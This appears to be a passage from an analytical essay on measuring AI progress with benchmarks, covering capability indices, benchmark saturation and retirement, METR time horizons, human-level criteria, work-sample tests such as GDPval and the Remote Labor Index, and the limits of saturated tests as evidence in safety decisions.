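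Adding benchmarks and models changes the estimates for models that nobody has retested. Epoch AI's *Overview* listed 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and the index now uses 59. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the record with 161 points, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's later edition puts them at 162.5 and 161.7. Claude Fable 5's rise of 1.5 points equals only about six weeks of progress at the recent rate, but it is larger than the gap between the two models. Both models' 90% intervals run from about 159 to 165, so the June record may have been noise.

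Anthropic built its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to a third-party web page titled *Epoch AI*. The method is the same as Epoch AI's, but the two sets of scores can't be compared directly because too few results connect Anthropic's benchmarks to the public ones.

### The rate of progress

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That is roughly 13 points a year on the ECI scale, where the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 0.84 of the paper's units. Epoch AI's more recent figure is similar, at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

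The evidence that progress sped up in 2024 is weaker. Ho and colleagues found the best-fitting break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase that falls just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. When they simulated histories with no acceleration, their procedure detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They note that METR's time horizons also suggest a speed-up in 2024, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four. This was separate support because their 38 benchmarks didn't include METR's results. The current ECI does include them, so it now agrees with METR partly because the two share data.

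Any estimate of how fast models improve also depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating ability to score. On an S-shaped curve, going from 90% to 95% takes 3.7 times as large an increase in ability as going from 50% to 55%. On a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the two take equal increases. Ho and colleagues found that both shapes fit the data about equally well. The order of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the claim in Epoch AI's *FAQ* that a 10-point gain is, "in theory", equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

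### What selection could do to the rate

Filtering a new test against one of the models that link it to a common scale can change where that scale places other models. Suppose the makers of the new test in the earlier example had filtered it against model C, and this lowered C's score from 32.1% to 20%. The best-fitting line through the three models' log-odds then gives the new test a difficulty of 3.1 and a slope of 1.2. D's score of 90% now places it at 4.9 instead of 4.0. D hasn't changed, but the measured progress from C to D has grown from 2 units to 2.9.

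Several of the ECI's 59 component benchmarks were filtered in this way, including Adversarial NLI, BIG-Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam. The effect on the index is probably small. The index leaves out models released before 2023, which excludes those used to filter the first two benchmarks. It still includes the models used to filter Humanity's Last Exam, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which helps to fix the scale. But models not used in that filter had no consistent advantage on the exam at launch, and each model's other scores limit the influence of any one test.

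A bias towards certain skills is harder to rule out. Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are unsaturated and widely used, and these already lean towards mathematics and coding because they need to be graded automatically. When models master a test, its successor often joins the index alongside it, as with ARC-AGI and OSWorld, the test of computer use. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight, and adding a successor can have much the same effect. The index could therefore give extra weight to the skills that improve fastest.

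The paper's robustness checks answer some of these concerns.

| Change to the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Randomly dropping some benchmarks, 100 times | Median of 0.54 units a year (95% of results from 0.43 to 0.64) |
| Using a different benchmark to fix the scale | Very small changes in most estimates |
| Adding data from before 2023 | 0.42 units a year |
| Comparing benchmarks that developers report with ones they don't | Models 0.12 units higher on the first kind, not statistically significant |

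Dropping benchmarks at random shows that no small group of them produces the result. It can't reveal a bias that the whole collection shares, because a random subset of a collection full of mathematics and coding is also full of them.

The last check was meant to detect whether developers had tuned their models to particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimised for" if at least one of eight major developers had published a score on it. The difference between the two groups was 0.12 units, or about a fifth of a year of progress, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large. But with only 19 benchmarks, the check could easily have missed a modest effect. Developers may also train for benchmarks without ever publishing their scores.

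A single number also leaves out specialised strengths. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, which tests how well models can work out where a photograph was taken. The index is therefore a limited guide to any particular skill, despite the strong general factor in benchmark scores.

### An index that drops saturated tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of current benchmarks. The company regularly replaces benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models and records each change in a version history.

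| Version | Removed or replaced | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January 2026 | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1, June | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 4.2, September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3, September | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0, October | Humanity's Last Exam, GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, CritPt | HLE-Diamond, FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, hard subset of CritPt v2 |

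Version 4.0 averaged ten benchmarks. By October, Artificial Analysis had removed, replaced or upgraded every one of them.

Scores usually fall when a harder test replaces an easier one. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, makes up 10% of version 4.3 of the index. If a model scored 80% on the old edition and 50% on the new one, the replacement alone would lower its index score by 3 points. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 51 on version 4.3 in September. GPT-6 Astra fell from 61 to 53.

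Opus 5 also went from leading Astra by two points on the earlier version of the index to trailing it by two on the later one. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Opus 5 scored 49.0%, a difference worth one point on the index. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two versions measure different mixtures of skills, but which model comes first can depend on when a company retires a test.

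Comparing scores across versions can hide progress altogether. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows GPT-5.2 in the lead with 51 points on version 4.0, and Opus 5 got the same score on version 4.3. On the ECI, GPT-5.2 scores 153.3 and Opus 5 scores 161.6. That difference of about 8 points represents about seven months of progress at the recent rate, which is close to the actual time between their releases.

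The Intelligence Index is better for choosing between current models, since it gives no weight to tests that all of them pass. Its scores are comparable within a version. The ECI is better for comparing models over a long period because it keeps old results and estimates how hard each test was.

### Measuring difficulty in human working time

METR's *time horizon* doesn't need overlapping tests because it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. METR pays programmers to do the tasks and times them, so it can place a new task on the scale before any model has attempted it. It then fits an S-shaped curve to a model's results, using the logarithm of human working time in place of an estimated difficulty. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model's chance of success is 50%.

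Time horizons are also easier to understand than points on an abstract scale. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85). Their formula for the horizon in minutes is exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is the capability score. For GPT-5, which scores 2.65, this gives about 180 minutes, matching the three hours that METR measured.

But a scale in hours still needs tasks that are too long for the best models. METR's suite has 228 tasks, and only 5 of them take people 16 hours or longer. A model with an even chance on each of those five would solve at least four 19% of the time, and would then look much more capable than it is. Lee reports that METR's Joel Becker said adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. The published interval, from 5 to 66 hours, covers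 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers willing to spend weeks on such a task, since many would have to leave their jobs.

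### The cost of keeping a record

Keeping easy items lets a benchmark place weaker models and detect when a strong model has got worse at something basic. But for a model that passes 99% of them, 1,000 easy items provide no more information about its ability than roughly 40 items at its own level. A small random sample of the easy items serves most of the same purposes and costs much less to run. With 50 easy items, a drop in accuracy from 99% to 90% would typically produce five failures instead of none or one. The sample has to stay secret, or contamination could hide the decline.

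Rerunning old models on new tests supplies the overlap that linking requires. For version 4.3, Artificial Analysis reports an average cost per task of $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1, so running them on a thousand similar tasks would cost about $3,300 and $7,600. Some old models can't be rerun because their developers have withdrawn them. Artificial Analysis has twice had to change a grader for this reason. Very old models also score close to zero on new tests, so comparing them with new models requires a chain of intermediate tests. If each link had an independent error of 0.2 units, five links would have a combined error of about 0.45.

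*Adaptive testing* reduces the number of items each model has to answer. The test starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, gives the model the most informative item for that level, and updates the estimate after each answer. Hofmann and colleagues tested this in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). Their method ranked models more accurately than the alternatives they tried, its scores varied less from step to step, and it did better on their measure of saturation. Its advantage over choosing items at random shrank as the number of items grew, but it still outperformed ordinary accuracy on the full benchmark.

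The main burden of adaptive testing comes before testing starts, because someone has to run many models on the items to estimate each one's difficulty and slope. Those estimates can go out of date if items leak or if a new kind of model finds different things hard. Each model also answers different items, so readers can't check the result by comparing percentages. And if a model passes the hardest item, adaptive testing has no harder one to give it.

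Regular refreshes limit contamination and restore headroom, but each one requires writing and checking new items. Scores from before and after a refresh also can't be compared directly unless some models are run on both versions. Changing the grader can affect scores too. When Artificial Analysis upgraded its graders for version 4.1.1, scores rose slightly even though most of the tests were unchanged.

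A retirement rule, published in advance, would stop the choice of date from favouring whichever model is ahead. For instance, a test could leave an index once it meets a stated definition of saturation. Applying the rule would require an audit to estimate the noise ceiling, and a fixed rule may keep a nearly exhausted test in the index for months. The rule would also need an exception for tests that turn out to be badly faulty, as SWE-bench Verified did. Testing can continue after a test leaves the index. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June 2026 but still runs it on new models, which preserves a link between its old and new results.

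## What benchmark scores can show about general human-level ability

A common scale shows how models compare with each other, but it has no fixed point for human ability. Some people therefore cite low scores on new tests as proof that models are far below human level, while others cite saturated tests as proof that models have reached it. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, would conclude that AI has reached human level only when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Others argue that models must be improving in general because benchmarks covering many subjects have saturated so quickly.

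### What a low score on a new test shows

A system with general human-level ability should be able to do what most people find easy. If people reliably solve a set of tasks and a model reliably fails them, the model lacks some ability that people have, no matter how the benchmark's makers found the tasks. Searching for such tasks is therefore a sensible way to refute a claim that a model has general human-level ability.

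But a low score on tasks selected this way doesn't show that models are far from human level, because it identifies a weakness without showing how common such weaknesses are. Suppose most people can do all 10,000 tasks in a pool, while one model fails 200 of them and another fails 6,000. If benchmark makers test each model on 200 of the tasks it failed, both models score zero, although the first can do 98% of the pool and the second only 40%.

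A low score is also a poor guide to how long a weakness will last, as the gains from step-by-step prompting on BIG-Bench Hard showed. Many failures can share one cause that is easy to remove. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional work and found stray black squares in more than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced. A prompt telling the model to visually check its files eliminated the squares. The prompt and some changes to the software around the model together raised the rate at which experts preferred GPT-5's work by about 5 percentage points.

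To conclude that models are far from human level, researchers need tasks drawn from a stated range of human activity without regard to whether models fail them. It also helps to analyze why models fail, because one improvement may fix a hundred failures that share a cause.

### What a saturated test shows

If a model answers every sound question on a test of some ability at least as well as people do, it is reasonable to credit the model with that ability. Otherwise, no result could count in a model's favour. But the conclusion covers only the specific ability tested, and holds only if the test measures that ability well.

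Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks shows how often that condition is in doubt. They began with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts code those that remained. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. In 61% of cases, the ability was a composite of several others, so a high average score could hide a weak component. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 32% of the papers compared models with a human baseline.

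These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out many tests that companies publish without peer review. It shows that papers often don't support their benchmarks' validity, but those benchmarks may still be valid.

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics problems. Its makers also presented it as a probe of informal reasoning, but a claim about logical reasoning in general would need evidence from other kinds of problems.

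One way to gather such evidence is to compare tests. Kearns describes two requirements from measurement theory: tests of the same ability should agree with each other (*convergent validity*), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). The strong general factor in AI benchmarks makes the first requirement easy to meet and the second hard. If two mathematics tests correlate at 0.90 with each other and at 0.88 with a law test, their agreement is weak evidence of a distinct mathematical ability, because nearly all tests correlate that strongly.

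Like effective dimensionality, the general factor can't reveal a weakness that every model shares. It therefore can't stand for general intelligence, and saturating a few tests isn't enough to establish general human-level ability. Saturated tests could establish it only if together they covered the abilities the claim includes, each with a suitable human baseline.

### Chollet's criterion

Chollet's proposal addresses the problem of shared, untested weaknesses. Developers can train for any fixed test, but not for one that nobody has thought of. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that even if a model scored 80% on ARC-AGI, people would need to look at how it did so, because training on millions of similar puzzles would still be memorisation. A continuing search for new kinds of task guards against such memorisation. It also sensibly leaves it to those who doubt that a model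 is generally intelligent to try to find a counterexample.

It is hard to decide when a search for tasks that are easy for people but not for a model has failed. Suppose a model fails one in 1,000 of the tasks that people find easy. Researchers who try 1,000 such tasks at random have a 37% chance of finding no failure. After 5,000 tasks, the chance is under 1%. In general, if a model fails none of N random tasks, its failure rate is probably below 3/N (with 95% confidence), but it may not be zero. A few hundred attempts by skilled searchers can be as informative as many thousands of random ones, because skilled searchers target suspected weaknesses.

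A large enough search creates the opposite problem, because millions of people looking for failures will probably find some even in a very capable system. They would probably find some in any individual person too, so the criterion, taken literally, is stricter than the standard we apply to people. Someone with face blindness can't do a task that most people find effortless, but we wouldn't conclude that this person lacks general intelligence.

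The verdict also depends on who searches for easy tasks that models fail. A company that wants to announce general intelligence has a reason to stop early, but contributors competing for a prize benefit from continuing. Both need to rerun the tasks, since a model can fail an easy one by chance, and they need a stricter standard for what counts as easy than ARC-AGI-2's two-person rule. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that people can dispute both which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

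The choice of tasks may matter most. If physical tasks count, AI could fall short of the criterion because of clumsy robots long after it matched people at office work. If only short puzzles with definite answers count, a model could meet the criterion and still be unable to run a project for several months. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle whether it meets Chollet's criterion, because people can still invent tasks unlike those games.

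The criterion would be more useful if people searching for easy tasks that defeat AI reported how often they succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, about 19% of the logged attempts stumped the models, and a log of everyday tasks could provide the same kind of figure. If a search's success rate fell from 19% to 0.1% under the same rules, with the same effort and equally skilled searchers, that would be good evidence that such tasks had become rare.

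### Whether repeated saturation shows general progress

Benchmarks in school subjects, competition mathematics, programming and visual puzzles have all saturated or come close. General improvement in AI models is a simpler explanation for this pattern than a separate cause for each benchmark, such as contamination or a narrow band of difficulty. Separate causes may explain individual cases, but they are very unlikely to explain all of them.

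Forecasting results seem to strengthen this argument. Participants in a large tournament on existential risk predicted several measures of AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, models did much better than participants expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Subject experts underestimated progress, and *superforecasters*, people with strong records on earlier forecasts, underestimated it even more.

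More recent forecasts were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was about right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and fairly close on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had relied on how hard they expected Cybench to be instead of extrapolating the trend in its scores, and so made the mistake of treating a low score as a sign that a test will last.

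Forecasters' underestimates of progress on those tests don't show that the progress was general, because scores can also rise unexpectedly fast when items are close together in difficulty. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. This could mean that AI improves faster on well-defined tests than in its effects on the world, but the analysis questions that reading because some of the other measures had little to do with AI progress.

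Whether repeated saturation is good evidence of broad improvement depends on how researchers chose the benchmarks. Suppose there are 100 distinct abilities, and models are improving quickly at 40 of them but hardly at all at the rest. If researchers picked 20 abilities at random and built a benchmark for each, the chance that all 20 would be among those 40 is less than one in 90 million. If all 20 benchmarks saturated, that would be overwhelming evidence that models were improving at most abilities. But if researchers build benchmarks only for abilities that are easy to grade and likely to improve soon, all 20 will saturate even though models are hardly improving at 60 of the 100 abilities.

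Real benchmark makers are somewhere between these extremes. Automatic grading favours mathematics and programming, where developers can also train models against checkable answers. Few people would use a test on which nobody scored above zero for a decade. But some of the tests that are now saturated were designed to be hard for the models of the time. Tests whose makers started from the work people do can help show how much the selection matters.

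### Samples of real work

To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they took the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose tasks are at least 60% digital. This gave 44 occupations, including nurses and lawyers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed them. OpenAI's models flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as those that would take five minutes, but the experts decided what to do with them. Patwardhan and colleagues don't describe removing any task because a model could do it.

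The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought work samples from 358 freelancers and ended up with 240 projects, including animations, architectural drawings and music (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The two organizations left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, but they didn't drop individual projects from other categories for that reason.

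Leaving out work that models can already do distorts a benchmark most when scores are near zero. Suppose writing had made up a tenth of the projects and models could complete 80% of the writing projects. Including them would raise a score of 2.5% on the other projects to about 10% overall, four times as high, but would raise a score of 40% only to 44%.

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares both tests with APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its makers used language models to help make the tasks harder.

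| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts in three professions wrote them |
| Influence of models on selection | Flagged overly simple tasks | Makers excluded some categories AI could already do | Helped make tasks harder |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
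| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

The scores measure different things, so differences in difficulty don't fully explain the gaps between them. On GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and the 74% combines wins and ties. On the RLI, evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work as at least equal to the freelancer's. APEX-Agents uses an AI grader with a list of required facts.

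On GDPval, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and tied 14%, for a total of 74%. Two equally good professionals with the same share of ties would each win 43% of the time, so GPT-5.2 Pro's total was well above parity, which is 57% rather than 50% when ties are included.

But GDPval's tasks leave out conversations with colleagues, proprietary software and much of the unwritten knowledge people pick up in a job. The prompts also supply context that a worker would normally have to find. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble identifying what it needed. A win rate also gives all losses the same weight. Experts who reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses rated most of them acceptable or better than the human work, but rated about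 3% catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

When the RLI was released in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that most economically valuable remote work "currently remains far beyond" the agents' capabilities. By July 2026, the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The number of projects completed by the best agent thus rose from 6 to 99 in about 13 months.

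Chance can't explain a rise of that size, since the latest score has a standard error of about 3 points. Better testing conditions explain part of the rise from 2.5%. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after an early round of improvements, so better conditions alone don't seem to account for the later gains.

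Grading is another possible source of error. At launch, the evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time, because both would reject almost everything. Mazeika and colleagues provide better evidence. They rechecked every project that evaluators had passed, along with 50 random comparisons, and found no wrongly rejected work in those comparisons. Human grading is still necessary. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge calibrated on older models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. Results that rely on AI judges could exaggerate recent progress.

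These work samples are the best evidence that progress extends beyond tests chosen for being easy to grade. GDPval chose tasks by economic importance, and most RLI projects existed before anyone thought of using them to test AI. Grading both requires human judgment, and models improved substantially on both. That improvement would be hard to explain if models had been getting better only at easily graded exams.

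The improvement is still uneven. GDPval win rates are lower on tasks that take people longer, but RLI success rates aren't. METR's time horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, so it doesn't apply to work like the RLI's. In July 2026, models could finish in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music that a skilled professional could write down quickly.

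Even a perfect score on both tests wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job, because a job involves more than completing separate tasks. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that workers delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, much as programmers already do. The Center for AI Safety suggested in November that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people, noting that the score was doubling every three months. The doubling can't continue for long, because a score of 41.3% can double only once without passing 100%. The projects also exclude teamwork and contact with clients, so the score doesn't cover all remote work.

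### Saturated tests in safety decisions

Developers also use benchmarks to argue that a model is too weak to cause a particular kind of harm. This argument requires much less evidence than a claim about general ability. If anyone capable of a dangerous task could pass a certain test, and a model fails it under good conditions, the model probably can't do the dangerous task.

The test has to be hard enough that a harmless model fails, but no harder than the dangerous task itself. In the table below, the chance that a model has a dangerous ability is 20% before testing. The pass rates are invented for illustration.

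| Test | Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Chance of the ability after a failure | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 95% | 5% | 1% | 83% |
| Harder than the dangerous task | 30% | 1% | 15% | 88% |
| Saturated | 99% | 95% | 5% | 21% |

Failing the well-matched test is strong reassurance, but failing the test that is too hard means little, because most dangerous models would fail it too. Almost every model passes the saturated test, so it can no longer support a claim that the ability is absent, and a pass barely changes the estimate of whether the ability is present.

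OpenAI's models have saturated one of its cybersecurity tests, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so the test can't place an upper limit on Astra's ability. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test, which leaves room to measure improvement in later models. That score isn't evidence that Astra is harmless, because an attacker may need only one working exploit.

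OpenAI also worried that exposure to old vulnerabilities had affected the results, so it built a new version of ExploitBench using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Contamination matters differently here than in a claim about human-level ability, because it can make a model look more dangerous than it is but doesn't make a failure less reassuring. A model that fails despite having seen the answers is probably weak.

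Poor testing conditions are the more serious risk. A low score can understate what a model could do with better support, as with the early RLI agents. A determined attacker might provide that support, so a safety test has to provide it too.

If a developer builds a safety test by adversarial filtering, keeping only tasks that its current model fails, the model's low score results from the selection and provides no reassurance. The developer should choose tasks according to what the harmful activity requires, and have a harder set ready before models saturate the first. If the harder tasks demand more than the harmful activity does, no benchmark result can rule out the ability, and the developer has to rely on other evidence or on safeguards.
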